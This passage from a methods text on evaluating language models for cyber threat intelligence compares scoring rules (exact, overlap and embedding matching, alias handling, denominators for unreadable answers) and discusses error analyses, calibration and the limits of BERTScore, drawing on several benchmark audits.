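Of the 45 pairs among the ten systems, 34 keep the same order under all eight rules. In the other 11, the leading system depends on the rule. GraphRAG, a general method for building graphs of statements from text, scores 0.000 under exact matching and 0.414 when the rule ignores the relation. Huang and colleagues' LLM judge gives it 0.44 on the 50 articles from the same collection.

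These figures are poor evidence about which system to buy, because the systems all used the same language model rather than the ones their developers had chosen. Fifty reports is also a small sample, and some of the 11 reversals may involve slight differences in score.

Hakim and Song then scored the output of their own pipeline, CTIForge, on 149 reports under seven rules. F1 was 0.16 under exact matching and 0.70 with an embedding threshold of 0.60. CTI-Nexus, an extraction system they ran on the same reports, had F1 scores from 0.24 to 0.73 and scored higher than CTIForge under all seven rules. The choice of rule therefore changed both systems' scores greatly but not their ranking.

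Part of the range comes from including exact matching, which is unsuitable for systems that write relations in their own words. But the overlap rule that Hakim and Song normally report gives 0.49 on the same output, still 0.21 below the embedding rule. Both of these are "soft" rules, and either would have been a reasonable choice for a paper.

Pooling all reports before matching can also inflate scores, because a model that wrongly extracts "the attackers use PowerShell" from one report can earn credit if the statement is true of another. Pooling raised true positives by 6.4% for CTIForge and 5.9% for CTI-Nexus, which added about 0.03 to each system's F1. Several public scoring programs pool reports this way, and Hakim and Song found the fault in their own program during the audit.

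They also re-scored the released output of CTIKG, another extraction system, whose published precision is 0.92. Its precision was 0.51 when they applied the overlap rule to subjects and objects only. They attribute the whole difference to the more lenient rule used for the published score.

A soft matching rule can also hide differences between outputs. One stage of CTIForge rewrites names into a standard form, which helps a team merge many reports into one database. This stage changed 54 of 1,571 statements in one language model's output, but F1 stayed the same to four decimal places because the overlap rule did not penalize the name variations that the stage removed.

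### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. When they re-scored the outputs, some of the largest changes came from how they treated responses in which a program couldn't find an answer.

One task in CTI-Bench, a threat-intelligence benchmark, gives the model a description of a vulnerability and asks for the matching CWE identifier. The original scoring program divides correct answers by readable answers. Google's Gemma-4 produced two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right, so its score was 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Most of the other outputs contained text but no CWE identifier, and some were one number repeated.

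| Model and CTI-Bench task | Correct / readable | Correct / all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, CWE identifiers | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Primus-Nemotron, CWE identifiers | 71.7% | 9.1% |
| Foundation-Sec, CWE identifiers | 69.1% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.3, multiple-choice questions | 66.1% | 24.7% |

Changing the denominator moves Gemma-4 from first to last of the ten models on the CWE task. Neither rank is a good measure of its ability on the task. It scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues reran it with repaired prompts and settings and used an LLM judge to read the answers.

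The two scores have a simple relationship:

correct / all = (readable / all) × (correct / readable)

Reporting both factors shows a developer whether to fix the output format or the answers. The second factor can still overstate a model's accuracy if the model gives readable answers mainly to easy questions.

Counting an unreadable answer as wrong is straightforward for a label but not for a numerical score. AthenaBench, a related benchmark, asks models to rate the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 and converts the average error D into a percentage, 100 × (1 − D / 7.7), with a minimum of zero. Its original program leaves out unreadable answers. When Berriche and colleagues counted them as having the largest possible error, 10, Gemma-4 fell from 85.4% to zero, and the median drop was 55.9 points. This penalty is so severe that a model that answered 23% of the questions perfectly and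 the rest unreadably would score zero, because its average error would be 0.77 × 10 = 7.7.

In alert triage, leaving out unreadable answers makes little sense, because something still happens to the alert. An unreadable answer is in effect an escalation if the alert goes to an analyst, and a dismissal if nobody looks at it. The evaluator can score the answer as whichever would happen in practice.

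### Exact match, prefix match and the last line

RedSage-Bench has 30,000 multiple-choice questions and three ways to score the same output. Exact match requires the output to be only the correct letter. Prefix match requires it to begin with that letter. The third method uses a pattern to find an answer letter in the text. None of the three is designated as the official score.

| Model | Exact | Prefix | Pattern |
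|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged, a small model trained for security work, gains 79.7 points from the change to prefix match because it often gives the right letter and then continues in prose. Exact match would be the fair measure if a downstream program needed only the letter, but Berriche and colleagues checked all eight benchmarks and found that none is meant to test format compliance. Prefix match can also credit wrong answers. For example, if the correct answer were "A", it would accept an output that began with "All four options".

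The position of the answer causes similar trouble. The prompt for CTI-Bench's severity task requires the rating on the final line, but the original program takes the last rating anywhere in the output. The two rules disagree in 30.4% of cases where at least one yields a rating. The rate is 96.5% for Primus-Merged, 0.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GPT-5.4.

The stronger models follow the format, so these choices barely affect them. Matching statements remains a problem even for the most capable models, which may write "Cobalt Strike" where an annotator wrote "Cobalt Strike Beacon".

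### Second names and related groups

In an attribution task, the model reads a report with the attacker's name removed and identifies the group. APT28 and Fancy Bear are two companies' names for the same group, so exact string matching would mark one wrong when the reference uses the other.

CTI-Bench has strict and lenient scores for its 50 attribution questions. The lenient score accepts an alias of the reference group or a different group that the benchmark's developers list as related. For example, it accepts Llama-3.3's answer of Transparent Tribe where the reference is SideCopy. Llama-3.3 had 22 correct answers under the strict rule and 35 under the lenient one. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 rose the most, from 32% to 62%. The order of the models hardly changed, and the top five were the same under both rules.

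Berriche and colleagues also report a gap of up to 70 points in attribution, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of aliases. It compares Llama-3.3's lenient score of 70% on CTI-Bench with its score of zero on AthenaBench, which uses a strict rule and a different set of 100 questions. Only the 30-point change comes from identical outputs, and it combines credit for aliases with credit for related groups. An analyst would probably accept credit for aliases readily but question credit for related groups.

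Accepting aliases requires a list of them, and the available lists differ. Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025), in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, collected 3,287 names for threat actors from 15 sources and linked them using eight published alias tables. MITRE's table has an average of 2.9 aliases per actor, while the one from ETDA, a Thai government agency, has 5.0.

When Roa and colleagues joined all the links, the names formed 977 clusters. Of these, 62% contain a single name, but the largest contains 520 names connected with the Chinese military. An evaluator who treated each cluster as one group would accept any of those 520 names in place of any other. The researchers found plain errors in the tables, and also links with an understandable origin. For example, analysts once attributed every intrusion that used the Winnti malware to a "Winnti Group", and later learned that several groups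 shared the malware.

Their graph records how many tables support each link, so an evaluator could remove some of the weakest links by accepting an alias only if at least two tables list it.

### Changes that needed new outputs

No scoring rule can recover an answer that the model never wrote. Several of the most dramatic results in the audit by Berriche and colleagues involve such missing answers, so they provide little evidence about metrics.

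| Change | Model and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop ending the output at the first line break | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| Raise the output limit from 5 to 16 tokens | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Use the documented random sampling instead of always choosing the likeliest token | Primus-Merged, CyberMetric | 17.2% | 57.2% |

Qwen3.6 wrote a line break while reasoning, before it reached an answer. GPT-5.4 never answered, because the service rejects limits below 16 tokens. The scoring program scored the error messages as answers, and 0.3% of them happened to contain the right letters.

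Berriche and colleagues reran all the benchmarks through one program with consistent prompts, limits and scoring. Of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places from their original rank on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose seven places on both SecEval and AthenaBench. The changes held up when they resampled the questions, but they ran each model only once per setup, so they could not measure the noise between runs.

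They then estimated how much of the reordering came from new outputs and how much from new marking. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. On AthenaBench, the orders under the old and new outputs had a correlation of 0.34 when the same pattern search was applied to both. Replacing the pattern search with an LLM judge on the new outputs hardly changed the order, with a correlation of 0.99. The corresponding figures for CTI-Bench are 0.59 and 0.89. Prompts and settings therefore accounted for most of the reordering on these two threat-intelligence benchmarks. The calculation leaves out the attribution tasks, where the choice of marking rule matters more.

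Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, found a similar effect in a benchmark where models turn threat reports into detection rules. The benchmark allows 70 messages per task, and a model that reaches the limit gets zero for the whole task, including steps it had already passed. This is the opposite of leaving failures out of the denominator. DeepSeek-v4-flash reached the limit on 12 of 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 with a higher limit.

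The zeros are partly due to chance. Another model, GLM-5.3-flash, reached a 250-message limit on two tasks, then finished them in 91 and 60 messages when Garg and colleagues ran them again. Kimi-K3 ranked first with the original limit and GLM-5.3-flash with the higher one, although a separate complete run of GLM-5.3-flash would have put it third.

### What a range of scores can show

Re-scoring shows whether a result holds under a different scoring rule. When a second LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, re-scored 437,508 stored outputs, it agreed with Berriche and colleagues' original judge 99.6% of the time and ranked the models in nearly the same order. By contrast, Hakim and Song's results show that a lead of a few hundredths of F1 can disappear under another reasonable rule.

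Re-scoring can't show which scoring rule is right. If a system scores 0.16 under one rule and 0.70 under another, the two numbers give no reason to prefer either rule. The width of the range also depends on which rules the evaluator tries, and adding a bad rule can widen it. Choosing between rules requires other evidence, such as the verdicts of human reviewers. In Hakim and Song's tests, reviewers disagreed with even the best mechanical rule on about three items in ten.

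Changing the scoring rule also does not correct errors in the reference answers. Berriche and colleagues looked for questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. They used a model with web search to check 998 of these against authoritative sources, and 238 of the reference answers were wrong. One question asks for the total length of a network packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The reference answer is 60, so a model that correctly answers 52 loses the point under any rule. The errors they found are a small share of the 48,662 questions.

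### Strict matching for identifiers, softer matching for names

How an item will be used can help determine which scoring rule to choose. A firewall compares addresses character by character, a hash with one wrong digit identifies no known file, and a CVE number with a missing digit refers to a different vulnerability or to none. Nobody can use a nearly correct version of these items, so a rule that gives credit for near misses doesn't measure usefulness.

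The overlap rule counts two strings as a match if one contains the other, so it wrongly matches 203.0.113.4 with 203.0.113.47, and CVE-2021-4422 with CVE-2021-44228, the Log4Shell flaw.

Before a strict comparison, the program should still remove the protective brackets from domains and put domains and hashes in lower case.

Names and relations need more tolerant matching, because people describe the same fact in different words. Huang and colleagues rejected exact matching for their benchmark because it would penalise many extractions that are correct in meaning. Roa and colleagues list variations in actors' names that a program can mostly remove without judgement. Examples are "apt32", "APT 32" and "APT-32", or "Callisto" and "Callisto Group". Misspellings such as "Kimsuki" for "Kimsuky" need a list of corrections.

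Loose word overlap is a poor substitute for such lists. The overlap rule matches "Fancy Bear" with "Cozy Bear" because they share one word of two, although they are different groups, APT28 and APT29. It fails to match "Fancy Bear" with "APT28", two names for the same group, because they share no words. It also matches "APT10" with "APT1", which are different groups, because the first name contains the second. An alias table would get all three cases right, though the evaluator should say which table was used.

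For relations, Huang and colleagues offer a method between exact string matching and embedding similarity. They write a separate search pattern for each reference statement, which allows for abbreviations, passive forms and common paraphrases but keeps the roles of subject and object. They trained their model with the patterns but scored it with an LLM judge. Writing a pattern for every statement is more work than setting one similarity threshold, but a reader can inspect the patterns to see what counted as correct.

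Reporting separate scores for each kind of item helps when an evaluator matches them by different rules. Suppose a collection has 40 indicators and 10 statements about relations, and a model returns all 40 indicators and 10 statements. Exact matching accepts two of the model's statements, and a softer rule accepts eight. The combined F1 rises only from 0.84 to 0.96, while F1 for the statements alone rises from 0.20 to 0.80.

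## Error analyses of threat-report extraction

A matching rule determines whether an item counts as correct, but two systems with the same precision can fail for different reasons. In an error analysis, a reviewer checks the items scored as wrong, or a sample of them, against the report to establish what each one is.

One of the two false positives from the Copper Heron report is a garbled address, 198.51.100.21, that appears nowhere in the report, so a program could catch it by searching the text for every returned string. The other is the victim's mail gateway, 192.0.2.8, which is in the report, but the model mistook its role in the attack. People often call both errors hallucinations, but here the word means only an item with no support in the text, such as the garbled address.

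### An audit of 350 full reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, noticed that earlier papers reporting a precision of 0.83 to 0.89 had tested models on texts of 18 to 106 words. They used 350 full reports on attack campaigns, averaging 3,009 words. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all now old, to name the attacking group, the campaign (the group plus a starting date), the CVE numbers of the vulnerabilities the group exploited, and the attack vector. These are the ranges for the three models with a plain prompt.

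| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| CVE numbers | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Attack vector | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

Precision equals recall in the first two rows, presumably because each report has one correct answer and the models gave one answer for each. If so, both scores equal accuracy.

Mezzi and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their conclusion that worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuning do little to help. Examples raised F1 on CVE numbers for all three models, from 0.76–0.80 to 0.81–0.85, but lowered it on groups. Fine-tuning made most scores worse but raised Gemini's F1 on attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87. They also repeated each extraction ten times with the randomness set as low as the services allowed. The intervals for precision, recall and F1 were at most 0.02 wide, but individual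 answers can change from run to run even when the average is stable.

The comparison with earlier papers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the datasets and models differ too. Mezzi and colleagues suggest that background information is the cause. A report on one attack often mentions other groups that used the same method, or other attacks by the same group, and a model can confuse these with the facts it should extract. They call this the intuitive cause but did not classify the errors to test it.

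### Thirteen answers for every correct one

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) sorts the extraction errors. It uses the same public collection of 315 reports describing 354 campaigns. Two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, extracted groups, CVE numbers and the techniques attackers used to gain initial access. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol served as a control to test whether a flagship model would do better. Qian fixed the prompts, scoring and pass marks before running the evaluation.

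Across the whole collection, recall ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, and micro precision, which pools all items, ranged from 0.03 to 0.34. The table gives results on the 93 test reports.

| Item and model | Precision | Recall | Items returned per reference item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, DeepSeek | 0.336 | 0.957 | 2.8 |
| Groups, GLM | 0.284 | 0.978 | 3.4 |
| Techniques, DeepSeek | 0.297 | 0.806 | 2.7 |
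| Techniques, GLM | 0.174 | 0.806 | 4.6 |
| CVE numbers, DeepSeek | 0.062 | 0.855 | 13.8 |
| CVE numbers, GLM | 0.069 | 0.884 | 12.8 |
| CVE numbers, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.057 | 0.899 | 15.8 |

The last column, recall divided by precision, gives the length of the model's list relative to the reference list. The models found nearly everything on the reference list but also listed many items that were not on it. The flagship model was no more selective about CVE numbers than the cheap ones.

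The extra items matter more if a team feeds the output into a database of linked facts, because each one becomes a false link. When Qian scored the links instead of the items, GPT-6.1-Sol's precision on CVE numbers was 0.049 and its recall was 0.750.

### Background mentions and inventions

A program first searched each report for the items scored as wrong. For each of the three models, at least 99.7% of the CVE numbers scored as wrong appeared in the report text.

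GLM returned an average of 15.1 CVE numbers per report. At a precision of 0.069, about one was correct and 14 were wrong, but almost all of the wrong ones were real CVE numbers that the report mentioned. Only about 0.2% of GLM's CVE numbers had no source in the text, so counting the 93% scored as wrong as hallucinations would overstate the hallucination rate by a factor of several hundred.

The search was deliberately lenient, so it may have missed some inventions. The unsupported share also varied, reaching 11.2% at the highest.

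To learn why the models returned these items, Qian sampled 360 of them, 60 for each combination of the two cheap models and three item types. Annotators judged whether the report mentioned the item, whether it belonged to the attack the report was about, and whether the model had linked it correctly. The sample included every unsupported item (10.3% of the sample), and Qian weighted the results to match the full output.

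Qian describes the weighted shares as a breakdown of the false positives, but they add up to 100% only if they include the 12.7% of items that match the reference list. The right-hand column shows the shares recalculated without those items.

| What the item was | Published share | Share of false positives only |
|---|---|---|
| Background mention | 65.6% | 75% |
| Relevant to the attack, missing from the reference list | 19.9% | 23% |
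| No support in the text | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Unresolved, or relevant but wrongly linked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| On the reference list | 12.7% | – |

The causes rank in the same order in both columns. The models returned so many CVE numbers that these probably dominate the pool, so the small share of inventions describes groups and techniques less well.

Two language models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, labelled the sample, and a third settled their hard disagreements. Qian discloses this and plans a human check. The two models' agreement on relevance, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.68 over all cases, below Qian's pass mark of 0.7, and 0.79 without the borderline ones.

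Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may make the same mistake. In another of Qian's experiments, DeepSeek checked whether its own group names were related to the attack, which is the same judgement the annotators had to make. It accepted 93.3% of the correct names and 92.5% of the wrong names that the text mentioned. The finding that the strings are in the text is solid because a search program confirmed it, but the split between background and relevant items needs the human check.

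Searching for a supporting sentence is harder than searching for a string. Qian tested whether the text contained the evidence that a model claimed for each item. At the strictest setting, the text contained it for 24% of GLM's items, 37% of DeepSeek's and 40% of GPT-6.1-Sol's. These rates are low mainly because models return official technique names where reports describe the behaviour. For example, a model may return "Spearphishing Link" for a sentence about a malicious hyperlink. Counting every item without a near-verbatim quotation as a hallucination would therefore greatly overstate the problem.

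### Incomplete reference lists

The collection's reference lists record the main entities of each campaign. If a list omits a second vulnerability, described in the report, that the same attackers used a day later, a model that correctly returns it gets a false positive.

Gaps in the lists account for part of the low precision. About 12.7% of the returned items match the lists, but the annotators judged 29.9% to be relevant and correctly linked. Complete lists would therefore raise overall precision to about 0.30, and most of the returned items would still be wrong.

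The lists also contain items that the annotators considered irrelevant to the attack, which make up 2.7% of the output. A few reports name only the operation and never the group. For instance, five reports on the Gamaredon group call the campaign "Operation Armageddon". A model can match the reference for these reports only by using information that isn't in the text.

Checking false positives reveals relevant items that the model found and the reference list omits, but not items missing from both. Recall against an incomplete list may therefore be too high or too low, and only a fresh reading of the reports would show which.

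### Why the two audits disagree on CVE numbers

Mezzi and colleagues measured a precision of 0.67 to 0.72 on CVE numbers from the same collection, about ten times Qian's figure, with almost the same recall. Dividing recall by precision gives about 1.3 returned items per reference item, against 13 to 16 in Qian's results. The models seem to have found the same vulnerabilities in both audits, and precision differed because the evaluators counted different numbers of other vulnerabilities.

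Qian attributes the difference from the earlier audit to scope. The earlier audit scored main vulnerabilities only, whereas Qian's program counts every CVE number the model returned. If a model returns the exploited vulnerability and 14 others from the background, precision is 1/15 = 0.07 when all of them count and 1.00 when only the main one does. This effect is larger than that of most changes to the matching rule, and it can occur even when both scopes use identical string comparison.

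The explanation is plausible, but Qian doesn't report scoring the same outputs under both scopes. The prompts may also have contributed, since Mezzi and colleagues asked specifically for the vulnerabilities the group had exploited.

In Qian's prompt experiments, asking only for the main entity raised macro F1 on groups from 0.68 to 0.79 for DeepSeek and from 0.64 to 0.80 for GLM, but did almost nothing for CVE numbers. Limiting the answer to three items raised DeepSeek's micro precision on CVE numbers from 0.060 to 0.381, but its macro F1 only rose from 0.219 to 0.226. The limit seems to have shortened some very long lists without making the model much better at picking the right vulnerability in a typical report.

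The right scope depends on the use. A team building a search index may want every vulnerability a report mentions, so for them the background items are correct. A team deciding what to patch because of this attack has to spend time checking the other 14.

### Other tasks produce other errors

Background mentions dominate when the task is picking the few main facts from a long report. Qian found the same pattern in 30 newer reports, from 2022 to 2025, where background mentions made up 51.2% of the total, although the annotators agreed less on those reports.

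*CortexCTI* (2026) presents a system for turning vendors' reports into a knowledge base, and sorts by hand all of GPT-5.4 mini's false positives on its reference set (155 entities and 63 techniques). In most of the entity errors, the model found the right name but gave it the wrong type, such as labeling a tool as malware. More than half of the technique errors confused a technique with its sibling, parent or child. Some of the others came from passages that describe no technique. Better descriptions of the categories might fix many of these errors, but they would do little for a model that confuses the attack being reported with an earlier one.

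Inventions and near-inventions are more common when the input is code. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tests whether models can recognise indicators in malicious scripts, where some addresses are visible and others must be worked out from the code. The most common false positive from two small models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B, was "prompt echo", in which the model returns something from its own instructions. Echoes made up 53% of the false positives from an 80-billion-parameter coding model and about 8% from a related 480-billion-parameter model. The strongest models' errors were mostly failures to reconstruct the hidden values.

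The benchmark also sorts errors by their later consequences. Some can be filtered out, some can be repaired (such as an address that a program can restore to its correct form), some need human review, and some mislead. F1 gives all of these errors the same weight.

### Indicators and the pattern-search baseline

Addresses, domains and hashes have fixed formats, so a simple pattern search can find almost every one in a report's text. On the Copper Heron report, it would return the domain, the hash and all three addresses. Recall is 4 / 4, but precision is 4 / 5 because the search can't distinguish the victim's mail gateway from the attacker's infrastructure.

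Longer reports contain many more harmless strings, such as links to the publisher's other articles. If 40 of 160 strings were indicators, a pattern search that returned all 160 would have a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. A language model can't beat that recall, but it can improve precision by rejecting the 120 harmless strings. It may also reject some real indicators, so evaluations still need to report recall, with the pattern search as a baseline.

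In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off on raw evidence instead of finished reports. They ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does, and two analysts independently labelled the evidence. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 separated malicious indicators from harmless ones better than static rules did, but the models recovered only a fraction of the labelled indicators, which precision alone would not show. Thirteen of 18 people who produce and share threat intelligence named separating the two kinds of indicator as a challenge, and a wrong indicator raises false alarms at every organisation that receives it.

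Scoring each type of indicator separately is useful. Reports seldom print the hash of a harmless file, so nearly every hash is worth returning. Domains are harder to judge. If attackers hide a file on a bakery's hacked website, the file's full URL is an indicator, but the domain belongs to the bakery. A team that wants to stop infections today might block the whole domain, while a team mapping the attackers' own servers would leave it out. As with expired indicators, the evaluator has to decide on the purpose before labelling the domain.

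### What calibration error measures

A team reading a new report has no reference list to check the extracted items against. The model's confidence may be the team's only guide to which items are wrong, and it is useful only if it is related to correctness.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the items it returns with 90% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. The evaluator groups items with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model returns ten items at 0.90 confidence, six of them correct, and ten at 0.50, five of them correct. The gaps are 0.30 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

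The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct item and 0 for a wrong one. In this example it is 0.29. Zero is the best value for both.

Mezzi and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of each answer. With a plain prompt, ECE ranged from 0.13 for attack vectors to 0.28 for CVE numbers. Attack vectors still had the worst Brier score of the four categories, at 0.46. This can happen because an overconfident answer and an underconfident one in the same group cancel out in ECE but not in the Brier score. Better extraction didn't always bring better calibration. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 on CVE numbers from 0.76 to 0.82 but also raised its ECE from 0.28 to 0.35.

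The services that Qian used don't provide token probabilities, so Qian asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Their average stated confidence was 80 to 90 or more, but only 5% to 32% of the items were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence was between 0.53 and 0.94 across the collection.

When a model's stated confidence is always about 0.90, ECE is roughly 0.90 minus precision. The very high ECE values for CVE numbers, 0.84 to 0.94, therefore add little to the finding that precision was about 0.06, and they depend on the reference list in the same way. When Qian used the annotators' labels instead of the list, the stated confidence was still far too high.

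This kind of overconfidence also occurs outside security. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarises broad evaluations that found systematic overconfidence, large effects from prompt wording, and no single best way to ask for confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, and the stated confidence of seven frontier models also failed a validity test. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence did.

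### Agreement across repeated samples

Qian also repeated each extraction with random sampling, using five extra calls per text, and recorded the share of runs that returned each item. This lowered ECE for CVE numbers to between 0.16 and 0.21.

Uncalibrated confidence can also be useful if it ranks correct items above wrong ones. Qian ranked the items by each signal and measured how much higher precision was in the top 30% than overall. A signal passed if precision rose by at least 0.10.

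| Signal and model | Groups | CVE numbers | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, DeepSeek | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Agreement, GLM | +0.23 | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| Stated confidence, DeepSeek | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Stated confidence, GLM | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Times the name appears, DeepSeek | +0.37 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Times the name appears, GLM | +0.34 | +0.08 | −0.06 |

Agreement is the only signal that passed in every column. For groups, though, counting how often the report mentions the name did better and needs no model, because reports tend to repeat the name of their main attacker. Counting fails for techniques because models use official names that the reports often don't.

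Agreement's gains for CVE numbers were small but close to the largest possible. If 6% of items are correct, even a perfect ranking, with all of them in the top 30%, reaches a precision of only 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20, a gain of 0.14. An analyst with a list of 15 CVE numbers could check the first four or five and usually find the right one, although about four in five of those checked would be wrong.

This also explains a result Qian reports as a failure. On the 222 reports outside the test set, agreement produced gains of about 0.06 for CVE numbers, below the pass mark. If precision there was near 0.03, the bottom of Qian's range, even a perfect ranking would have gained only 0.07 and could not have passed.

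Answers can be consistent and still be wrong. In Qian's ranking of groups by agreement, 11 of the first 13 names were errors. An analyst who accepted the top of that list unchecked would have done worse than by choosing at random.

Qian tested this further by adding one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence tied a made-up vulnerability to the attack, DeepSeek returned it in 95.6% of cases and GLM in all of them. This test is harsh because an extractor is supposed to return what a report states, and the models could not have known the sentence was false. The results are more damaging for another version, in which the sentence mentioned a made-up vulnerability but explicitly said it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek still attached it to the attack in 26.7% of the reports, compared with 4.5% for GLM. DeepSeek's average stated confidence in these wrong answers was 98 out of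 100, and on average about three quarters of its repeated samples agreed.

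## Tests of BERTScore and other text-similarity metrics

An error analysis needs separate items that a reviewer can mark right or wrong. A paragraph describing an attack isn't divided into such items, so many evaluators use BERTScore, BLEU or ROUGE to measure how similar it is to a reference paragraph. A high score is good evidence that both texts are about the same subject, but much weaker evidence that the answer has the right address, group or conclusion.

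### How BERTScore compares two texts

BERTScore starts by computing the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each output token and each reference token. The table below shows invented similarities for the reference "hackers stole passwords" and the output "attackers took passwords yesterday".

| Output token | hackers | stole | passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| attackers | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
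| took | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| passwords | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| yesterday | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Precision is the average of the highest value in each row, and recall is the average of the highest value in each column:

precision = (0.93 + 0.88 + 0.98 + 0.63) / 4 = 0.86

recall = (0.93 + 0.88 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.93

F1 is 0.89. The two texts have only one word in common, so ROUGE-L would be 0.29.

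The reference has no counterpart for "yesterday", but the word still adds 0.63 to the precision total because BERTScore matches every token to its closest counterpart, however poor the match. This is why unrelated texts score well above zero. If random sentence pairs averaged 0.60, rescaling would turn the F1 of 0.89 into (0.89 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.73.

Extra claims lower precision, while omissions lower recall. If the output were just the word "passwords", and its embedding stayed the same, precision would be 0.98 and recall 0.75. CyberTeam's printed formula computes only precision, so it is a poor fit for tasks where omissions matter. Meng and colleagues use the metric for one such task, which has 23,265 test cases and involves reconstructing the sequence of events in an attack.

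The score also depends on the model that produces the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues found no configuration that was clearly best. They recommend F1 for machine translation and a large RoBERTa model for English text, and warn that the multilingual model is less stable for languages with little training data. A BERTScore of 0.85 is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the embedding model, whether the score is precision, recall or F1, and whether it has been rescaled.

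### A wrong address in a 24-token sentence

Suppose a reference sentence tells a company to block the server that controls Tidewrack, the malware in the Copper Heron report. A model copies the sentence but gets part of the server's address wrong. The sentence has 24 tokens, of which two are wrong. As an illustration, let the two wrong tokens have a similarity of 0.70 to their best match and the other 22 a similarity of 0.99:

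(22 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.70) / 24 = 0.97

A team that followed this sentence would block the wrong machine and leave the attackers' server reachable. If the two wrong tokens were a group's name instead, the sentence would name the wrong group as the attacker and get the same score.

The wrong tokens can have a similarity as high as 0.70 because language models tend to give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. Two addresses or two hacking group names can fill the same place in a sentence, but the difference between them matters to an analyst.

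An error also lowers the score less in a longer text. The score falls by the number of wrong tokens times the drop in similarity per wrong token, divided by the length of the text in tokens. In the 24-token sentence, that is 2 × 0.29 / 24 = 0.024. In a 240-token summary with the same mistake, it is 0.002.

If another model writes a correct sentence in its own words, and its tokens have an average similarity of 0.93, that sentence would rank below the one with the wrong address. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.80 would make the gap look larger, with 0.83 for the wrong sentence and 0.65 for the correct one, but would not change the ranking.

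BERTScore software can give rare tokens more weight. If each of the two wrong tokens counted five times as much as the others, the wrong sentence's score would fall to 0.90, below the paraphrase. But this remedy is unreliable for addresses, because the software usually splits them into short pieces such as "113", which may not be rare in a collection full of addresses.

### Tests with scrambled and negated facts

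Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on an adversarial paraphrase task, in which two sentences can share almost all their words and still mean different things, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York." BERTScore was more robust on such pairs than the earlier metrics. This makes sense because an embedding depends on the surrounding words, while a count of shared words is the same for both sentences. But a metric can beat BLEU on these pairs and still give a wrong sentence a high score.

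In *MedMeta*, a harsher test, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had language models write the conclusions of 81 published medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. In one condition, each model received the abstracts of all the studies the meta-analysis had used. In another, it received the same abstracts with their factual claims systematically negated. The models did not detect the false claims and wrote fluent conclusions from them. Ha and colleagues compared each conclusion with the published one using BERTScore and a panel of three LLM judges, who scored each conclusion from 0 to 5.

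| Model | BERTScore, true abstracts | BERTScore, negated abstracts | Judges, true abstracts | Judges, negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

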